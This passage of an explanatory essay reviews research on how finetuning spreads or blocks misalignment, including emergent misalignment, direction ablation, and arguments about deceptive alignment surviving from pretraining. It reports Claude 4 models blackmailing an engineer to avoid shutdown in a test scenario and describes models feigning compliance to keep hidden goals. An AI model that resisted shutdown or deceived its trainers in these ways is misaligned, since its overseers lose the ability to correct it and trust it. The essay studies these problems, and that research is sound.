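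The proof is short for a linear model. Correcting errors of total size ‖r₀‖ requires moving the weights by at least ‖r₀‖/σ, and each unit of movement changes the other outputs by at least γ, so those outputs change by at least γ‖r₀‖/σ. In a nonlinear network, the gradients change as the weights move, so some of the movement leaves the original tangent space, and the outputs no longer change linearly with the weights. Both effects grow with the square of the initial error, while the change in the linear case grows in proportion to it, so the linear change is larger than both if the initial error is small enough.

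We can check the bound on the two-weight model started at (3, 0), where training on (1, 1) moves the weights only along the diagonal. A step of length 1 along the diagonal changes the output for (1, 1) by 1.41 and the output for (1, 0) by 0.71, so σ is 1.41 and γ is 0.71. The initial error is 1, so the output for (1, 0) must change by at least 0.71/1.41 = 0.5. It falls from 3 to 2.5. For the input (1, −1), the changes in the two weights cancel, so γ is zero and the output stays at 3.

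In this example, a penalty on distance doesn't solve the problem of spillover. With λ = 1, the output for (1, 0) falls by only 0.33, but the output for (1, 1) falls by 0.67 instead of the required 1. The spillover is still half the change in the output for (1, 1), because the penalty reduces the distance moved without changing the direction.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes squared error, smoothly changing gradients, a small initial error and plain gradient descent that fits the examples exactly. It also requires the training examples' gradient lists to be linearly independent, which is realistic only for very small datasets. For example, 6,000 answers of 100 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, give 60 billion outputs, more than a model with 32 billion weights could adjust independently. Even when the gradient lists are independent, the bound weakens as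 examples are added, because γ is then a minimum over more directions.

We also can't predict the kind of change from a lower bound on its size. The tangent space depends on the inputs and the pretrained weights, not on the target answers. Requests for code therefore give much the same space whether the answers are secure or insecure, though not exactly the same, because a language model's earlier answer tokens become part of its later input. Yet only the insecure answers produced malice. The geometry can explain why some spillover occurs, but the errors that training corrects, and the features it strengthens to correct them, determine what kind of spillover it is.

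Awasthi and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data with linear models, two-layer networks and a small network with one attention layer. They trained each model on two groups of inputs, each close to its own six-dimensional subspace. They then finetuned it on 8 to 100 examples from one group with altered targets and measured the spillover, which is the change on the other group. With 32 examples, spillover in the attention network rose from about 0.006 when the groups shared no directions to 0.149 when they shared all six. A distance penalty greatly reduced the movement of the weights, but spillover remained large when the groups overlapped heavily.

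Finetuning changed the models' outputs at least as much on inputs further from the finetuning data as on closer ones. In one experiment it changed them more, partly because the researchers moved the inputs away by making their values larger, which also enlarges any change in a linear model's output. No test involved a language model, and the researchers acknowledge that finetuning of real models needs more detailed study.

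### Blocking chosen directions

If the direction of movement matters more than its length, a developer might do better to forbid particular directions. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced a method of this kind, concept ablation finetuning. They first look for internal directions that represent unwanted concepts, using sparse autoencoders or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which signals vary most. During finetuning they remove each chosen direction v, scaled to length 1, from the internal signal h:

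h' = h − (h·v)v

The method removes a direction from the model only during training. Strengthening that direction then can't lower the loss, so training has to reach a different solution. Drake and Eberstadt report that this reduced misalignment from finetuning on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

Drake and Eberstadt tried a version that removes only their single misalignment direction, using a rank-32 adapter on Qwen2.5-32B. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction instead. The model learned the intended task about equally well in both cases, writing insecure code 8.0% of the time with the misalignment direction removed and 10.4% with the random one removed. But ordinary finetuning produced insecure code about 28% of the time, so removing any direction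 at all may have weakened the intended skill. Each result comes from a single run.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a penalty instead of removing a direction completely. They select features that cause misalignment when strengthened and reduce it when weakened. A frozen copy of the original model gives each feature's normal activity z₀, and for features that rise with misalignment the training loss becomes

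L + λ · E[Σ max(0, z − z₀)²]

The penalty applies only when finetuning raises a feature above its normal level or, for features that fall with misalignment, lowers it below that level. Across six kinds of bad advice and flawed code, the penalty cut misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the intended task fell by about 4%. The intended task was itself to give bad advice, which makes it harder to separate from misalignment than the tasks in most practical uses.

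The misalignment came back with much longer training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that the model had started to use other features or layers with a similar function. Blocking a few directions leaves billions of other weight changes possible, and continued training can restore the misalignment through them.

Interfering with a direction can also make misalignment worse. When Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the misalignment direction throughout full finetuning on bad medical advice, misaligned answers from a 7-billion-weight model rose from 24% to 50%. Subtracting random directions caused no increase. Training had apparently compensated for the subtraction by strengthening the misaligned behaviour, and the excess remained after the subtraction stopped. They conclude that removing a direction is safe only for some data. But the experiment doesn't show that concept ablation would fail in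 the same way, because a model can offset a constant subtraction but can't restore a direction that the projection above deletes.

### Other defences and their costs

The opposite intervention relies on the same compensation. If a developer adds an "evil" direction during training and removes it afterwards, finetuning puts less pressure on the model to develop that trait itself. Kaczér and colleagues compared this with several other defences on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows their results for harmful medical advice, as percentages of misaligned answers. An ideal defence would lower the first column and leave the second unchanged.

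| Training | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary finetuning | 19.75 | 51.73 |
| Penalty on changes in internal signals | 20.21 | 51.27 |
| KL penalty on outputs | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| "Evil" direction added during training | 0.17 | 29.67 |
| Prompt that tells the model to be malicious | 9.75 | 52.47 |
| 5% random harmless examples | 4.42 | 52.00 |
| 5% selected harmless examples | 1.48 | 52.35 |

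The general penalty on internal changes didn't help at the strength tested. The KL penalty did, but it can prevent useful learning. On an artificial task that swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, ordinary finetuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while finetuning with the KL penalty never exceeded 1%. Adding the "evil" direction lowered performance in reinforcement learning on school mathematics, where a 3-billion-weight model scored 38% to 66% with it and 91% without it.

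Requesting bad behaviour in the training prompt works much like the educational control in the original experiment, since it provides an explanation for the flawed answers that doesn't require a malicious character. When Drake and Eberstadt described the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise during training, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero, and insecure code fell from about 28% to 10%.

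Mixing in harmless examples gave the best balance. Kaczér and colleagues selected answers that other misaligned models assigned much lower probability to than an aligned model did, and excluded refusals. Training on these answers penalises the model for becoming malicious in general but still lets it learn the medical data. This method restricts the search by changing the training data rather than by constraining the weights.

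### Traces of the training data

Narrow finetuning leaves traces in a model's activations even where its answers look normal. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared activations on the first five tokens of ordinary web text before and after finetuning. They studied 33 models trained on false facts, bad advice, a word game or number lists that instil a preference for cats. The average difference in activations indicated the subject of the training data, and adding a scaled-up version of this difference to a model's activations made it write text that resembled those data.

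An AI agent that was given these differences and could ask each model up to five questions identified the broad purpose of the finetuning in 91% of cases. An agent with 50 questions but without the differences did so in 39%. Finetuning on broad chat data left little or no trace of this kind.

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cake, a constant push towards cake lowers the loss on all of them. When Minder and colleagues reset the signals along the difference to their original values, the loss on the finetuning data rose. The loss on ordinary text fell in two of the three models they tested, so the push had been making those two models worse at predicting ordinary text.

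Mixing pretraining data into the finetuning set removes most of this bias. The group added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding just 4,000 made the traces much weaker. With 80,000, the text produced by amplifying the difference was hardly closer to the training data than normal output was. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Concept ablation, which worked well against misalignment, did little to remove the traces.

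## Whether finetuning can change goals and abilities formed in pretraining

Narrow finetuning can change a model's behaviour on topics it never covered. Safety researchers also worry about the opposite, that finetuning meant to make a model safe changes too little. They reason that pretraining leaves a model with tendencies, and perhaps with goals, meaning outcomes that its choices consistently favour. Many different models would fit the finetuning examples. A light finetuning run, with few examples or steps, ends at one that is close to the pretrained model and differs from it mainly where the examples required a change. By this reasoning, a bad tendency that no example exposed survives and may reappear once the model is in use.

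In the two-weight model, for example, training on (1, 1) never changed the output for (1, −1). Emergent misalignment shows that finetuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated inputs, so staying near the pretrained weights doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour. The worry that finetuning will leave bad goals or abilities in place also depends on pretraining having produced them.

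### Arguments for and against inherited deception

A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal, for instance by keeping the model in use until it can pursue that goal freely. According to one argument, pretraining followed by finetuning is more likely to produce such a model than training on the final task from the start.

Suppose pretraining has produced a model whose goal is to predict text, and developers then finetune it to win human approval. The model already contains a lot of information about what people approve of. Gradient descent could replace the old goal with approval, which may be about as hard as learning the new goal from scratch. It could also keep the old goal and connect the model's abilities to the information about approval, so that the model seeks approval as a means to its old goal. Keeping the old goal is the smaller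 change, so finetuning would be more likely to produce a deceptive model.

The argument is less clear for a model that aims at whatever its trainers want and identifies this through an internal pointer. Finetuning would have to redirect the pointer, while a capable deceptive model could work out the new target as it runs. But the pretrained model's knowledge also helps gradient descent redirect the pointer. If pretraining had produced a deceptive model, that model would probably have learned enough about training to expect finetuning and pretend to comply.

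This comparison holds the final model's abilities constant, which is unrealistic because few tasks have enough data to train a capable model without pretraining. It also doesn't apply to a pretrained model that has no goal of this kind.

The opposing argument is that deceptive alignment has a less than 1% chance of arising in AI powerful enough to transform society, if developers train it much as they do now. A deceptive model needs goals that reach beyond the current training episode and must know that it is a model in training. Pretraining does little to favor either. The loss scores each prediction separately, so a model isn't rewarded for predicting one word badly in order to do better later.

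Long-term goals and an understanding of its situation also help a model deceive only if it has both. As a rough illustration, let the benefit of deception be g·s, where g measures how far ahead the model's goals reach and s how well it understands its situation. If both start at zero, a small increase in either one alone brings no benefit, so training increases neither. However, a model might come to understand its situation for another reason, such as learning to predict papers about machine learning, and a small increase in g would then bring a benefit. A defender of the original argument could reply that slightly longer-term goals would still bring no benefit, because deception helps only if the goals extend past the end of training.

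For finetuning, the opposing case depends on the order in which a model acquires these properties. A pretrained model already has features for following instructions and for ordinary ethical considerations. If the model has these features before it has goals, finetuning only needs to connect its behaviour to them. A separate goal would reduce its reward on any training example where that goal led to different behaviour. The danger arises if a model instead has a long-term goal before it understands what its trainers want.

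Both sides assume that a pretrained model understands a lot about human wishes, but they disagree about whether it already has a goal of its own. If it does, keeping that goal is a smaller change than adopting the trainers' goal; otherwise, adopting the trainers' goal is the smaller change.

### Path dependence

Path dependence is the degree to which a model's final behaviour depends on the details of its training, such as the order in which it learned its features. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes two extremes. Under high path dependence, similar training runs can produce very different models. For example, copies of BERT finetuned on the same data sometimes generalised very differently. Under low path dependence, all runs converge on much the same simple solution. Some small networks trained on arithmetic do this, settling on an exact algorithm after a long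 period of apparently aimless learning.

Hubinger expects deception by default whether path dependence is high or low, but for different reasons. With high path dependence, a model first learns rough substitutes for the intended goal. For example, an agent in a video game learned to run to the right instead of fetching a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand edge. Later the model understands the intended goal better but still pursues the substitutes. Correcting them takes many small steps, whereas turning them into long-term goals takes few. The model would then behave well to keep training from changing those goals.

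If path dependence is low, which model training produces depends on simplicity. A deceptive model can be simpler than an aligned one because it can store any simple long-term goal and work out the desired behaviour as it runs, while an aligned model has to store the whole intended goal, or at least a reliable way to find it. The extra reasoning makes the deceptive model slower, but Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more than speed.

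These conclusions concern heavy training on tasks so varied that a model can't do well without fully understanding what its trainers want. Hubinger guesses that pretraining alone won't produce deceptive language models, because prediction is a simple goal. He is more worried about finetuning for complicated goals such as human approval.

Hubinger doesn't discuss light finetuning separately, but the scenarios have implications for it. With high path dependence, a lightly finetuned model should keep much of what it learned in pretraining, good or bad, so checks on the base model would be informative about the finetuned one. With low path dependence, the starting point should stop mattering only if training lasts long enough to reach the common solution.

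The two-weight model shows how long that can take. Suppose we add a penalty of 0.005(w₁² + w₂²), which slightly favors small weights. At a learning rate of 0.1, training from any starting point eventually brings the weights close to (1, 1). Starting from (3, 0), the model fits its example closely within a few dozen steps, but its prediction for the input (1, 0) is still 2.35 after 100 steps and reaches 1.01 only after 5,000. The result of a short run can therefore depend heavily on the starting point even when the result of a very long run doesn't.

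### Small changes over intact abilities

Abilities are easier to test than goals. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers whose pretrained abilities they knew, because the training data came from simple programs and artificial grammars. They finetuned the models on related tasks, then looked for the original abilities by trying to read the relevant information from the models' activations, removing small parts of the network, and finetuning the models again on tasks that needed the old ability.

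The abilities formed in pretraining were usually still present after finetuning. Finetuning had typically added a small, localised change, which the group calls a wrapper, that made an ability seem lost. Removing the wrapper or training briefly on a suitable task brought the ability back.

A model with two weights in sequence shows why this might happen. Its output is g·a, where a = 10 is the strength of an ability and g = 1 is a gate that passes it on. Finetuning trains the output towards 0 with the loss ½(ga)². At first, the slope is ga² = 100 for the gate and g²a = 10 for the ability, so the gate changes ten times as fast. As the gate closes, the slope for the ability approaches 0. With very small steps, training ends at g = 0 and a ≈ 9.95, so the ability loses only 0.5% of its strength.

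If later data require an output of 10 again, the slope for the gate starts at 99.5. If both numbers had shrunk to 0.1, each slope would start at only about 1. A hidden ability can therefore return much faster than a new one can develop.

Jain and colleagues' tasks were cleaner than real ones, and a large language model's abilities overlap in ways that make it unlikely that a single gate controls each one. Heavier finetuning can also damage the ability itself, as it did in the experiments with high learning rates. An ability can survive without a goal of using it, so a model may still be able to write malicious code but have no tendency to do so unless asked.

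### Whether finetuned models drift back

Later finetuning often undoes safety training, even when the new data are harmless. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute this to the size of the pretraining data. They treat a model as a compressor of a large pretraining set D₁, a small alignment set D₂ and a still smaller set for further training. As this last set grows, compression of both earlier sets worsens, but it worsens roughly |D₁|/|D₂| times as fast for D₂, or about 1,000 times as fast if the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger. They compare this to two springs in series, where the softer spring stretches further.

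The theorem assumes a data distribution and a model trained on all three sets together. Developers train on them one after another, so the theorem alone can't explain what gradient descent does.

To test whether models resist alignment, the group finetuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved versions after each third of the data. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were large, such as 0.2268 against 0.3229, but the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. Lower loss is also a doubtful measure of how easily a model reverts, because if the earlier versions' answers were more predictable, almost any model would have a lower loss on them.

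In its other experiment, which measured behaviour, the group finetuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. Safe and unsafe conversations gave a similar result. The initial fall was faster in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in TinyLlama versions with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

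Ji and colleagues interpret the fast fall as a return to the pretrained distribution. But training on negative reviews makes a model write negative text whether or not it did so before finetuning, so the fall needn't be a return to that distribution. The TinyLlama result could also reflect general fragility, since Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes small models more sensitive even to random noise in their weights.

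Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the reversal without giving pretraining a special role. Let s be the probability that a model gives an aligned answer, q⁺ its distribution over aligned answers, q⁻ its distribution over the others, and p the distribution of the new training data. For answers of one token, in the simplest version of their theory, a step of supervised finetuning changes s in proportion to

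s(1 − s) · [(q⁺ − q⁻)·p − s‖q⁺‖² + (1 − s)‖q⁻‖²]

The first term in the square brackets is the effect of the new data, and the other two are what Huang and colleagues call the rebound. The sum of squares ‖q⁺‖² is large when the model gives few different aligned answers, and ‖q⁻‖² is large when it gives few different misaligned ones. Suppose a model is aligned 90% of the time and spreads its misaligned answers evenly over ten options. If it always gives the same aligned answer, the rebound is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If it also spreads its aligned answers evenly over ten options, the rebound is only −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. Safety training on varied answers should therefore be harder to undo than training on a stock refusal.

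The formula works in both directions, so a strongly misaligned model should be easy to reverse too. Nothing in the formula specifically pulls the model back towards its pretrained behaviour. If the new data match the answers the model already gives, the terms cancel and s stays the same.

In experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and film-review sentiment, Huang and colleagues found that after later finetuning had weakened aligned behaviour, models relearned it faster than they had first learned it. Safety training can thus have a lasting effect, much as pretraining does in the gate example. The theory assumes that examples influence each other in roughly the same pattern throughout training, which is more plausible for short runs. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that individual examples contribute unequally to the reversal, so the number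 of new examples isn't all that matters.

### Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI

If a model's tendencies come partly from what it has read about AI, developers could change them by changing that text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-weight models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They filtered out most of this text for one model. For two others, they added synthetic articles, stories and papers in which an AI behaves well or badly. These made up about 1% of the tokens.

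They then gave each model scenarios in which an AI assistant chooses between an aligned and a misaligned action, for example when it could deceive its developers or avoid being shut down. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any finetuning.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios the synthetic text covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
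| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models were then finetuned on the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose earlier training included text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time in the covered scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

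A small amount of pretraining text thus seems to have had more effect than all the finetuning. But the finetuning's safety examples were mostly about dangerous requests and toxic language, while the synthetic text was about the kinds of choices in the test. Finetuning also changed what the models had learned. After it, the model that had read about badly behaved AI was better aligned than the one trained on ordinary web text.

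The text also didn't need to come early. When Tice and colleagues added it only in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of them synthetic, the finetuned model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added it throughout pretraining. A billion tokens is about 0.2% of the total, so this extra stage was a fairly light finetuning of a finished base model. The kind of text seems to matter more than whether the model reads it during the main part of pretraining.

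Heavier finetuning may remove the effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a similar test on a model comparable to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained it on 340 million tokens from the same collection, about either good or bad AI. They then finetuned it on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, using supervised and reinforcement learning but no safety training.

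On multiple-choice scenarios like those in the documents, the models still differed in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, text about bad AI usually helped about as much as text about good AI, compared with no such text. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, average scores didn't differ significantly. Perhaps the documents mainly made the model more alert to the issue, regardless of how the AI in them behaved.

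*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports a more lasting effect. It examines why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, and the researchers concluded that in agent tasks the models fell back on expectations from their pretraining data, which included many stories about dangerous AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

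Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, possibly because that reinforcement learning, unlike OpenAI's, also rewarded harmless behaviour.

Conversational finetuning also worked if the examples were good enough. On three tests of agents, 30 million tokens of examples in which the model did not take similar opportunities to misbehave lowered the rate of harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the model's values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of examples in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test.

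The advice involved no tools and no dilemma for the AI itself, yet training on it changed how the model acted as an agent. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour well beyond the training topics. Both results are evidence against the assumption that finetuning leaves a tendency unchanged in situations the examples don't cover.

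### What a little finetuning reveals

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier training determines a model's behaviour where finetuning does not. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a base model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about an invented charter for assigning ships to trading runs, and another copy on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then gave both copies general instruction training and finetuned them on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

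On new cases where the two motives conflicted, the charter copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit copy chose profit 92% of the time, so earlier training did settle the ambiguity. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive, those figures fell to 13% and 46%. In conversation, the charter copy still endorsed the charter about as often as before. The conflicting examples probably supplied most of the gradient, like the separating examples in the tests with two cues.

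The charter text also had a limited effect. When finetuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, earlier training on text about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. In a different model, this earlier training made a difference of 34 percentage points after supervised finetuning on ambiguous examples, but only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most conditions had a single run. Also, 190 million tokens is tiny compared with pretraining, so a tendency present throughout trillions of tokens might be harder to override.

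People often infer that if a little finetuning produces a behaviour, the behaviour was already close to what the model had learned. These results help to judge that inference, which is often sound for complicated abilities. If each of the 164 examples shows a choice of one of five ships, the choices contain at most about 380 bits of information. That is far too little to teach a model to read a list of offers and compare prices, so the model must have been able to do this already. The superficial alignment hypothesis relies on similar reasoning.

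But 380 bits is more than enough to indicate which of two familiar rules to follow, which takes only one bit. How easily a model can be finetuned is therefore poor evidence about its goals. A few conflicting examples weakened the charter motive in one copy and the profit motive in the other, so neither result can show which motive a model had really learned beforehand.

The inference also fails for very simple behaviours, such as always naming the same chemical reaction, because they need little prior knowledge. It can fail for new facts, such as the hundred news events that Raghavendra and colleagues taught a model. And a small change in the weights may be enough to produce a behaviour that the model never shows without it. In the gate example, changing a single weight moves the output from 0 to almost 10.

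A better test would be to finetune one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, and count the examples each takes. Researchers could then repeat the experiment on a model whose pretraining data lacked the relevant text. If the behaviour took far fewer examples than its opposite, but only in the model pretrained on that text, pretraining would be the likely cause of the difference.
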